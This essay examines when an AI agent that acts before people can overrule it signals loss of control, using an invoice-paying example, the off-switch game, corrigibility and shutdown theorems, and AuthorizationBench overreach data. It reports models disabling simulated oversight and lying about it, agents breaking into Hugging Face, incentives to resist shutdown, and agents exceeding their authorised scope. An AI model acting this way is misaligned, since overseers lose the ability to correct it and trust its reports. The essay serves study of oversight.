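# When an AI system keeps its overseers from overruling it: how to judge whether this is a warning sign of loss of control

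## What it means to be unable to overrule an AI system

A small company connects an AI system to its bank account and tells it to pay suppliers' invoices. When an invoice for £1,800 comes in, the system matches it to an order, sends the money and adds a line to a log, which the bookkeeper reads later in the day. Usually nobody has reason to complain, since the company wanted the system to take over this work from the bookkeeper. But suppose the invoice was a duplicate, and by the time she reads the log the bank can no longer recall the money. She had the authority to stop the payment but couldn't use it, because she didn't learn of the payment until it was too late.

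Software of this kind is called an AI agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that more than 100 experts published in February 2026, defines an agent as an AI system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". The bookkeeper is the agent's overseer, meaning a person or body with the authority to direct, correct or stop an AI system. To overrule the agent is to cancel, stop or reverse one of its decisions before the effects become permanent.

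Many agents act first and notify people later, often because their owners set them up that way. Researchers worry about a different case, in which an AI system treats the people who could overrule it as obstacles and works around them. This behaviour might be an early sign that people are losing control of the system. Both cases can produce the same log entry, so anyone judging one first needs to know exactly what the bookkeeper lacked.

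In their review of agent research, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the person who delegates authority to an agent, the operator who approves or monitors its work, and the people its actions affect. Here the owner delegates, the bookkeeper monitors, and a supplier still waiting for the misdirected money is affected. Zhu and Cai also treat the agent as more than its model, the trained network that produces the text and the choices. A "harness" surrounds the model and is the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions. Outside the harness is the environment, in this case a bank with its own rules about recalls. Whether the bookkeeper can stop a payment depends mostly on the harness and the bank, so a better model would not give her more time to do it.

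### Four powers

An overseer can have four different powers over an agent's work, and having one doesn't guarantee having the others. The bookkeeper might be able to approve each payment beforehand, stop it while the bank still lists it as pending, or reverse it afterwards through a recall or a refund. She might also be able to change what the system does next time by lowering its spending limit, rewriting its instructions or switching it off.

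Refusing approval, stopping and reversing all overrule a particular decision. Changing the system doesn't recover the £1,800 already paid, but it lets overseers prevent more bad payments. A company can have either power without the other. One company may use instant transfers that no bank will recall, yet be able to reconfigure its agent in a minute. Another may have refund agreements with all its suppliers but no way to alter its agent, because the contractor who installed it left with the password. The second company has the more serious problem, even though it gets its money back each time and the first does not.

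The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. By that definition, an overseer who cannot reverse a single act by the system, such as a payment, may still have control of the system.

Reversing an action also tends to leave some of its effects in place. A refund restores the balance, but if the agent attached the wrong customer's bank details to its payment message, the recipient still has those details.

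### Ten levels of automation

Long before language models, engineers were grading machines by how much they leave to people. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how operators control underwater vehicles from a distance. The quoted phrases below use Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 wording of the scale, and the right-hand column applies each level to the invoice.

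| Level | What the machine does | The invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The bookkeeper pays it herself |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The agent lists everything she could do with it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The agent suggests paying or querying it |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The agent recommends paying |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves | The agent pays once she clicks "approve" |
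| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | The agent pays at noon unless she objects |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | The agent pays and always sends her a notice |
| 8 | "informs the human only if asked" | The agent pays and produces the record if she requests it |
| 9 | Informs the human only if the machine so decides | The agent pays and may or may not mention it |
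| 10 | "decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human" | The agent pays whatever she does |

At level 7, the system acts first and notifies the overseer afterward. This is a common design choice. A bank's fraud filter, for example, blocks a card and then texts the cardholder, and few customers would prefer it to ask permission while a thief is using the card. The overseer gives up the power to approve the action beforehand and usually the chance to stop it midway. She can still undo the action if it is reversible, and she can still change the system because she always learns what it did.

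Levels 7, 8 and 9 give the machine the same job, but they differ in who controls the information. At level 8 the overseer has to ask for it, so she must first suspect that there is something to ask about. At level 9 the machine decides whether to tell her, and at level 10 her wishes have no effect. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) states that people cannot control what they cannot see. The company with the invoices may believe that it bought level 7, but a log that people see only if they open it is closer to level 8.

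The scale is limited here because it ignores what the machine is acting on. Level 7 is harmless for filing documents but risky for wiring money. Zhu and Cai object to any single scale of autonomy for much the same reason. They grade agents separately by the authority people give them, how long their tasks and permissions last, and how directly their actions affect the world. A hard-to-reverse action at a low level of autonomy can deserve more care than an easily reversed one at a high level.

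*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the three common patterns for overseeing current agents as approval before execution and review after execution. With approval before execution, the agent pauses before every potentially consequential action, as at level 5. With review after execution, it acts and a person inspects the result "before committing or continuing". This resembles level 7 but is safer, because the result stays provisional until someone has looked at it, like a code change that has not been deployed. Some actions, such as bank transfers, have no provisional stage unless somebody builds one.

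In the remaining pattern, escalation, the agent runs by itself until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops and waits for a person. This saves overseers much of their attention, but it catches only the errors that set off a trigger. A rule that stops payments above £5,000 or to new suppliers would let the duplicate invoice through, and so would a confidence trigger if the agent were confident in its mistake.

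Zhou and colleagues treat the degree of autonomy as a setting of the harness, adjustable for each task, tool and organisation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has permission modes that range from working fully autonomously to requiring user approval for every tool use. The same model can therefore run at level 5 in one organisation and level 7 in another. If an agent acts before anyone approves, that by itself is evidence about its settings and only weak evidence about the model.

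### The time it takes to overrule

Sheridan and Verplank's original version of level 6 had the machine inform the operator in plenty of time to stop it. How much time is plenty? Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, supply the parts of an answer. Drawing on cybernetics and control theory, they describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, repeated until the goal is met. Each part can fail through delay. Indicators lag behind events, people hesitate, and an intervention that would have worked earlier arrives when it no longer can. For an overseer this comes down to a condition:

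*time to notice + time to decide + time to intervene < time until the effect becomes permanent*

The intervention window is the time between when an overseer learns of an action and when it is too late to undo it. If she needs more time than that to decide and act, she cannot overrule the action, even if her job gives her the authority to.

In the invoice example, suppose a payment becomes final 10 minutes after the agent sends it. The bookkeeper checks the log once an hour, and she needs 4 minutes to decide that a payment is wrong and get the bank to cancel it, so she must see the entry within 6 minutes of the payment. If payments go out at random moments, the wait until her next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes, so she can overrule the agent in only 6 out of 60 cases, or 10%.

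In general, the share of payments she can catch is (*T* − *R*) / *C*, where *T* is the time until a payment is final, *R* is the time she needs to decide and act, and *C* is the gap between her checks. This holds as long as *C* is at least *T* − *R*. Training her to react in 2 minutes instead of 4 raises the share from 10% to about 13%, and even an instant reaction would raise it only to about 17%. Checking every 6 minutes would let her catch every payment, though it would disrupt the rest of her work. Holding each payment for a little over an hour before it becomes final would also work. An immediate alert would achieve the same with the least disruption, provided she is at her desk, because she would notice the payment almost at once and need only 4 of the 10 minutes available.

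The bookkeeper's real chance of stopping a doubtful payment is lower than the formula gives, for two reasons. First, the timing of payments may not be random. An agent that runs its batch just after the hourly check leaves her no chance to cancel, even though every cancel button is still in place. Second, the calculation assumes one doubtful payment at a time. Thirty doubtful payments in an hour, at 4 minutes each, would take two hours of work. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and the calculation supports this, since the bookkeeper's cancel button does nothing nine times in ten.

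### From one payment to loss of control

A late log entry is far less serious than what researchers usually mean by loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the phrase for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency response scheme on the difference between extremely costly and impossible, because people can still plan for a recovery that is extremely costly.

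Other definitions are broader. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who found the term "poorly defined to date". It treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and counts even a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails as technically a case. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, defined loss of control as having no reliable way to direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). That definition does not consider how difficult or expensive it would be to regain control. One could stretch it to cover a bookkeeper who can stop only a tenth of an AI agent's payments, although her employer can still constrain the agent by cutting its spending limit.

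A plain reading between these extremes works best for judging a particular system: people have lost control when they can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what the system does. This reading doesn't specify which people. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to somebody and to some level of goals. For example, the bookkeeper may have lost control of Tuesday's payments while the owner can still disconnect the agent. If the owner can't, perhaps the software supplier can. The February definition covers only systems "outside of anyone's control", so it would apply only if the bookkeeper, the owner and the supplier had all lost control.

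Researchers also divide loss of control into active and passive. In the active kind, the AI system itself undermines control, for instance by hiding what it does or disabling a monitor. In the passive kind, people stop exercising control because they have come to rely on the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the active kind in its loss-of-control chapter and treats over-reliance elsewhere, as a risk to human autonomy. Active loss of control can be unintended or deliberate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that a system may circumvent oversight through unintended behaviour or because somebody designed it to.

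### How the power to overrule disappears

In the accounts office example, the bookkeeper finds that she can no longer stop payments. This could have happened in three ways.

An AI system's designers may have left out the power to overrule it. The company chose instant payments with no holding period, perhaps for good commercial reasons, so no one could cancel a payment once it was made. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a mathematical model with this feature. At each step an AI agent either acts or asks, while a human simultaneously chooses to trust it or to oversee it. The human has a say in what happens only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee. If the agent acts, the human cannot override it, a restriction meant to represent settings where forcing an intervention is too burdensome or not feasible. In a simulated grid world, the agent learned to ask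 near danger and committed no safety violations. That result is encouraging within its limits, but the human's safety there depends on the agent continuing to ask.

People may also lose the power to overrule an AI system because they stop checking what it does. For example, a bookkeeper who receives alerts about an AI agent's payments might stop opening them after two hundred correct payments in a row. Overman and Bayati, following the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, attribute this to unwarranted trust and to decisions too numerous or too complex for anyone to check. The 2026 edition adds evidence on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct its mistakes when correcting took extra effort, or when they already thought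 well of AI. Labelling data is very different from supervising an agent with a bank account, so the size of the effect may not be the same, but effort probably matters in both. A company can meet a legal duty to appoint a human overseer and still have one who no longer checks the system's decisions.

The last possibility is that the AI itself removed its overseers' power to overrule it, for example by switching off the alerts. This is subversion of oversight, and assessors would check for deception and self-preservation, two of the seven indicators that *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets out alongside a system of warning levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when confronted.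 The instruction accounts for much of this behaviour, so the result is better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do unprompted.

The bookkeeper and the missing money are the same in all three cases, but each case needs a different fix. Only the last involves the AI acting against its overseers.

### What the system is aiming at, and who still has control

A report that an AI system could not be overruled may be evidence about whether the AI is pursuing the goal its developers and users intended, or about whether anyone still has control of it. These are separate questions. An agent can do exactly what was intended, such as paying genuine invoices promptly, in a set-up that leaves nobody able to stop it, while the owner of an agent with a badly wrong goal might notice and disconnect it within a minute.

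An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how easily a failure of a model's alignment, the fit between its goals and people's intentions, can be confused with a failure of corporate oversight. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's AI panel, said the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. This went beyond the laboratory evidence in the February report. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied that the panel had mistaken a failure of corporate oversight for a failure of alignment.

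The panel was mostly asking about the agents' aims, while its critics were asking about the company's control. They also differ partly in emphasis. The panel gave neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation, but said it was more gravely concerned that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. The incident was halted, but the panel did not take this as assurance that people could stop a more capable agent. The halt also doesn't show why these agents acted as they did.

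## Why an AI might act without waiting to be overruled

An AI system can have a reason to bypass its overseers even if it doesn't want to harm them or preserve itself. It only has to conclude that acting is better than waiting for their answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an AI would reach this conclusion, using a small mathematical game between a human and a robot that is trying to do what is best for the human. In models of this kind, "believes" and "prefers" describe how a system chooses and don't imply that it has an inner life.

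### The off-switch game

The robot has an action in mind, such as paying the £1,800 invoice, but isn't sure whether it would be good for the human. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. This is worth whatever the action turns out to be worth.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the human what it proposes and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

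If the human never makes mistakes, the robot cannot lose by waiting for her decision. She allows good actions and stops bad ones, so the robot keeps every gain and gets 0 in place of each loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this, and also that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The same logic explains why free information never makes a sensible decision worse.

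Real overseers do make mistakes. Suppose a payment is worth +10 if the invoice is genuine and −10 if it is a duplicate. The agent puts the probability that it is genuine at *p*, and the bookkeeper misjudges invoices of either kind with probability *e*. If the agent pays at once, it can expect

*10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)*

If it waits, a genuine payment goes out only when she judges correctly, and a duplicate goes out only when she doesn't. The agent can then expect

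*10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)*

Waiting beats acting only when *e* is below 1 − *p*. (It must also beat switching off, which requires *e* to be below *p*, but that matters only when the agent thinks the payment is probably bad.)

| Agent's confidence that the payment is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the agent stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
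| 50% | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 70% | 4 | 6 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

An agent that is 70% confident that an action is right should wait for a bookkeeper's review even if she gets nearly a third of her decisions wrong. If it is 99% confident, it should wait only if she errs less than once in a hundred decisions, and few people check invoices that reliably.

Put another way, the threshold means that waiting helps the agent only if a veto would change its mind. When a bookkeeper with a 10% error rate vetoes a payment, an agent that was 70% confident that the payment was right should drop to about 21%, and would then agree with the veto. An agent that was 99% confident should drop only to about 92%, and would conclude that the bookkeeper had probably made a mistake.

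The agent may make this calculation with unjustified confidence. Suppose it is 99% confident that each invoice of a certain kind is genuine, but only 70% of them are. It pays at once, expecting 9.8 per payment, but gets 4 on average, when waiting would have brought 6. The agent was trying to do what was best for the bookkeeper, but bypassing her left her worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise warn designers that an agent which is overconfident in its evaluations "will be difficult to correct". An AI that bypasses its overseer may therefore have good aims but judge its own accuracy poorly.

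Designers can't solve this by making agents as unsure as possible about what people want, because an agent with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence warrants reduces the value a robot produces, and does so more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The thresholds in the table also apply only when a bad payment loses as much as a good one gains. If a bad payment lost 1,000 instead of 10, even the agent with 99% confidence should wait for a bookkeeper who is wrong 40% of the time. But with the original stakes, if the delay loses just 0.1, an agent with 99% confidence no longer gains by waiting, even for a flawless overseer. So an agent that underestimates the harm of a permanent mistake, or overestimates the harm of a pause, will bypass people more often than it should.

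An AI is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch. But an overconfident agent would treat competent adults the same way.

### When an overseer becomes an obstacle

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot that models the human as a chance event, like lightning that might hit the switch. For this robot, a veto is unrelated to whether the action was good. Waiting risks interruption with no benefit, so it never beats the better of the other two choices.

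In the invoice example, 70% of invoices are genuine and the bookkeeper has a 10% error rate, so she vetoes 34 payments in every 100, of which 27 are duplicates and 7 are genuine. Paying at once is worth 4. An agent that takes into account that her vetoes fall mostly on duplicates values waiting at 6, so it waits. With the same bookkeeper and the same vetoes, an agent that considers only the 34% chance of being interrupted values waiting at 66% of 4, or 2.64, and pays at once.

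An AI treats its overseers as obstacles when it counts a veto as a risk of interruption and no longer as information about what people want. Such an AI won't wait for a possible veto, however confident or unsure it is. An overconfident AI may leave the same log entries, but it still learns a little from each veto, and it would wait again if it estimated its own reliability more accurately.

When the robot's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve, with average *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can separate the two ways of counting a veto:

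*gain from waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C*

*S* measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's real value, and *C* is the chance that she reverses the robot's best guess. The term with *C* is what the robot would lose if her reversals were random, and the term with *S* is what it gains because her decision depends on the action's value. That gain disappears if the robot is already certain of the value or if her decision is unrelated to it.

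*S* and *C* describe a single decision in which the robot can learn more only from the human's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. This seriously limits how well the analysis applies to current agents, which can search a company's records without asking anybody. Overman and Bayati cite a later extension of the game in which private information can lead even an AI that shares the human's aims to resist shutdown. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is fallible, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The invoice example shows that uncertainty isn't always enough, because an agent that is 70% confident still bypasses a bookkeeper who errs 40% of the time.

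### Why many goals could favour avoiding shutdown

The robot in the off-switch game aims to benefit the human, but an older argument does not depend on that assumption. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, because these aims help with a very wide range of final goals.

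An agent with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can do less to achieve that goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent whose only goal is to get invoices paid on time has this reason even without a survival instinct, and it has a similar reason to avoid a bookkeeper who holds up payments.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this argument conflates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goal with the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he applies the point to shutdown. An agent may have several goals, including respect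 for human preferences, and something that serves one may set back others. The conclusion that it will resist shutdown doesn't follow unless we specify those goals and how the agent weighs them.

Thorstad is also unpersuaded by attempts to prove the thesis mathematically. The best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, involves an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Each room contains several states to move between, while shutdown is a single state with no exit. Most of the possible ways to shuffle rewards among the states put something better in a room than in shutdown, so in this sense "most" agents would avoid shutting down. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep forever. The same theorem then implies that most agents will choose to go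 there. Either overseers have an easy way to retire a dangerous AI, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second conclusion, and it seems more likely, since real training doesn't assign goals by shuffling them.

These objections are strong against the conclusion Thorstad is attacking, that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. They are weaker against the modest claim that matters to the bookkeeper. An invoice agent could skip an approval step because it slows the work, without wanting power over anyone, and an agent trained mainly on completed payments may have few other goals that would stop it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* partly supports the thesis. It finds that even when an agent's desires are picked at random, rational choice is biased towards preserving those desires and towards options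 that leave less to chance. The second bias would count against waiting for someone else's decision, which usually leaves more to chance.

### What a correctable AI would have to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described the kind of AI that wouldn't behave this way. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as correction, and they set four minimum conditions:

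1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates new systems.

The fourth condition is the closest to the power to overrule. An agent could switch off whenever anyone asked and still fail this condition. For instance, without disobeying anyone, it could move its payments to just after the hourly check, so that the bookkeeper could no longer cancel them.

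Soares and colleagues then tried to give an agent a goal that would make it accept a shutdown button. The natural design scores the agent on its task if nobody presses the button, and on shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 points and shutting down is worth 2, and the agent expects a press with 50% probability. Its expected score is 6. If telling a lie would cut that probability to 10% but take 1 point off its task score, its expected score would rise to 8.3, so it lies. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent gains by provoking people into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting both scores at 10 removes both incentives, but it makes the agent indifferent to the button, and the third and fourth conditions require the agent to look after it. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

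They were also sceptical of two simpler solutions. One is to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button, which they argue only gives it a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, which is also the remedy in the off-switch game. Their counterexample is an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction without knowing what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Its programmers gave it the wrong goal, and it is uncertain only about how to achieve that goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot is uncertain about what the human really wants. Building an AI with that kind of uncertainty is much harder than assuming it in a game.

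### Thornley's theorem

The button example assumes an agent that maximises a numerical score. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, has a more general result about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. These choices change only the probability of a press. He proved that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press.

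The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions. Thornley went through them looking for one that designers could train an agent to violate, so that it would remain useful but not interfere with the button.

| Condition | What it requires | Thornley's view of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | Shows some promise, but known designs still have faults |
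| Backward Induction | It predicts its next choice and takes this into account now | An agent that can't think one step ahead is hardly useful |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It cares about results, and not about whether it tampered with the button | The natural candidate, but hard to make reliable |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to it | Perhaps possible, but unlikely to help |
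| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | Perhaps possible, but unlikely to help |
| Better Chances | It prefers a higher probability of the prospect it likes more | Any minimally sensible agent needs this |

The result follows from the last condition. Tampering makes the prospect that the agent prefers more likely, and under the other conditions the agent loses nothing by tampering.

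The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley argues that useful agents will usually have one. He imagines an agent that prefers to discover more facts. It can live a short or a long life and find between 0 and 5 facts in either, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If its preferences are transitive and also complete, meaning that it can rank any two prospects, it can be neutral about at most 6 of these pairs. In at least 30 pairs, then, it prefers one life to the other, and so has a preference about the button that determines which one it gets.

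A useful agent must also be patient enough to give something up now for a larger return later. Thornley shows that the same patience makes it willing to give something up to tamper with its shutdown button. He calculates that an agent that would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one would give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to govern AI agents, treats this trade-off between being useful and leaving the button alone as the main lesson of the theorems.

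On the third condition in the table, Thornley argues that nobody could be confident that training an agent to dislike tampering had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of, and there are many others, including misleading arguments, threats and decoy buttons. Or it might learn a general dislike that is too weak to stop it when an unusually good opportunity comes up. Training alone therefore can't guarantee that the agent won't tamper, though it may still make tampering much rarer.

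### Does a request to stop change the answer?

Thorstad accepts Thornley's mathematics but thinks it leaves out the effect of a human asking the AI to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting, it would normally rather eat it than drop it, but it prefers to drop it if he asks. In the same way, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and the AI should revise its estimates. If it cares about human preferences, it will also no longer be indifferent between heeding a request and tampering with the shutdown button after one. It then breaks the third condition in the table, so the theorem no longer applies to it. To defend the pessimistic conclusion, someone would have to argue that future AI systems will badly misunderstand what people want or care little about it.

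This is a good reply when a disaster is possible and somebody has given a warning. Even a confident AI should take a warning seriously when the potential loss is enormous, just as the agent with 99% confidence should wait when a bad payment costs 1,000. The reply is weaker for routine decisions. With 10 at stake on each side, a veto from a fairly reliable bookkeeper still leaves that agent 92% sure that it was right. If the agent acts first and notifies people later, nobody makes a request until the action is over, so the agent has no warning to learn from.

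Thorstad's argument is also narrower than the problem Soares and colleagues posed. He lists their four conditions but addresses only whether an AI would shut down when asked, setting aside deception, the repair of safety measures and preserving people's ability to correct the system. Even if he is right about that, and right that shutdown experiments prove little about catastrophe, an agent that always obeys requests could still leave its overseers no time to make one.

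### Conditions under which more autonomy does no harm

Overman and Bayati prove a more encouraging result for their Oversight Game, where an agent either acts or asks and the human can't override it once it acts. Whenever the agent does better by acting than by asking, the human does no worse.

The result requires two conditions. First, the game must have a single shared measure of value, called a potential, that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own value does when only that player changes behaviour. Second, the human must get no separate benefit when the agent asks more often. The simplest way to meet both is to give the agent and the human the same reward. The theorem is then close to obvious, because anything good for one is equally good for the other. The agent must also actually do better, not just expect to. The guarantee doesn't cover an overconfident agent that wrongly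 expects to gain by acting, like the one in the invoice example.

Overman and Bayati reach a stronger conclusion for players who share a reward that deducts points for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. If the players have any safe way to work together, there is a safe way that uses the least oversight, and neither player can then reduce the deductions further by changing behaviour alone without making the pair unsafe. This requires people to specify beforehand which actions are unsafe.

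Some protection remains when the two players' rewards differ slightly, but it weakens quickly. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to *κ* points per step, and each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, the human's loss when the agent stops asking can reach 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*). With *κ* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.99, that is 40 points, or 400 times the most that either player's reward can differ from the shared one in a single step.

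They also tested the idea on language models, using 144 simulated tasks in which an assistant handles things like payments and smart locks with incomplete instructions. After training on 114 of the tasks, the assistant asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones, averaged over ten runs. So a model can learn to ask selectively when its reward makes asking worthwhile. But a second language model played the human, and it chose to oversee at 99.8% of the risky steps. A person who has just seen two hundred correct payments in a row is unlikely to be as attentive.

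## Establish what the AI was allowed to decide

An assessor should begin with the agent's authorised scope, meaning the actions that an overseer has allowed it to take without asking again. If an agent makes a duplicate payment that the company discovers too late to recall, for example, the company may have told it not to check first. Independent action within the authorised scope is benign autonomy, as long as the overseer can still learn of it and overrule it. Action outside the scope is overreach, even if it does no harm.

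Harm is a poor guide to which of the two has happened. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. The deleted emails are only promotions, so she loses nothing important, but the agent has made a decision she had kept for herself. The invoice agent, by contrast, cost its company £1,800 but may have done only what the company asked.

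### A contract in three parts

Zhang and colleagues describe each delegated task with an "authorization contract", which has three parts:

1. The instruction is what the person asked for, in ordinary language.
2. The completion criteria state what counts as finishing the task.
3. The out-of-authorisation actions are the particular things that the instruction did not allow.

They judge completion and overreach separately, because an agent can overreach while completing its task. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply.

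A contract for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Part | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Pay suppliers' invoices that match an order |
| Completion criteria | Each supplier has received what the company owes, once, and the log shows the payment |
| Out-of-authorisation actions | Paying an invoice that matches no order, changing a supplier's bank details, raising its own spending limit |

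Under this contract, the duplicate payment is a mistake in authorised work, because it fails the completion criteria but isn't one of the excluded actions. If the company had also told the agent never to pay anything twice without approval, the same payment would be overreach.

Assessors usually write the contract after something has gone wrong, and they may be tempted to add whatever the agent did to the third part. They can guard against this by using only material that existed before the incident, such as the instruction, the agent's settings, company policy and earlier approvals. They also shouldn't treat access as permission, because an agent that can delete files may not be allowed to. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues left the excluded actions technically possible in their tests.

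### How often agents overreach

Zhang and colleagues built their test, AuthorizationBench, from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They collected the cases from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into a task for an agent in a simulated environment, then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressures on the agent to create another 242 tasks. Four models attempted all 286 tasks in three harnesses, with low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs across 24 configurations.

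The agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its workspace. It searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and ran out of steps before finishing the task.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect overreach in one of them. That conclusion is too strong for everyday use, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overreached and included pressures that might make it happen again. But they counted only the excluded actions listed in each contract, so they may have missed other kinds of overreach.

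The comparisons within the study are more useful to an assessor than the overall rate. Agents overreached in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so a manager who checks only that the work is done will miss most of the overreach. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, and the change across individual pairs of model and harness ranged from a fall of 5.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.6.

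An assessor also shouldn't assume that overreach means somebody attacked the system. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when the environment contained malicious instructions.

### Does asking first prevent overreach?

In 31.8% of the runs, the agent consulted the user before completing the task. It overreached in 14.0% of these runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. Because the agents themselves chose when to ask, this correlation doesn't show that making agents ask would cut overreach by about a third.

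Suppose asking has no effect, and agents overreach in 10% of tasks with an obvious boundary and 25% of tasks with an obscure one, whether or not they ask. But an agent is more likely to ask when it can see a boundary. If the boundary was obvious in 73% of the runs where the agent asked and 23% of the runs where it didn't, the overreach rates would be about 14% and 22%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

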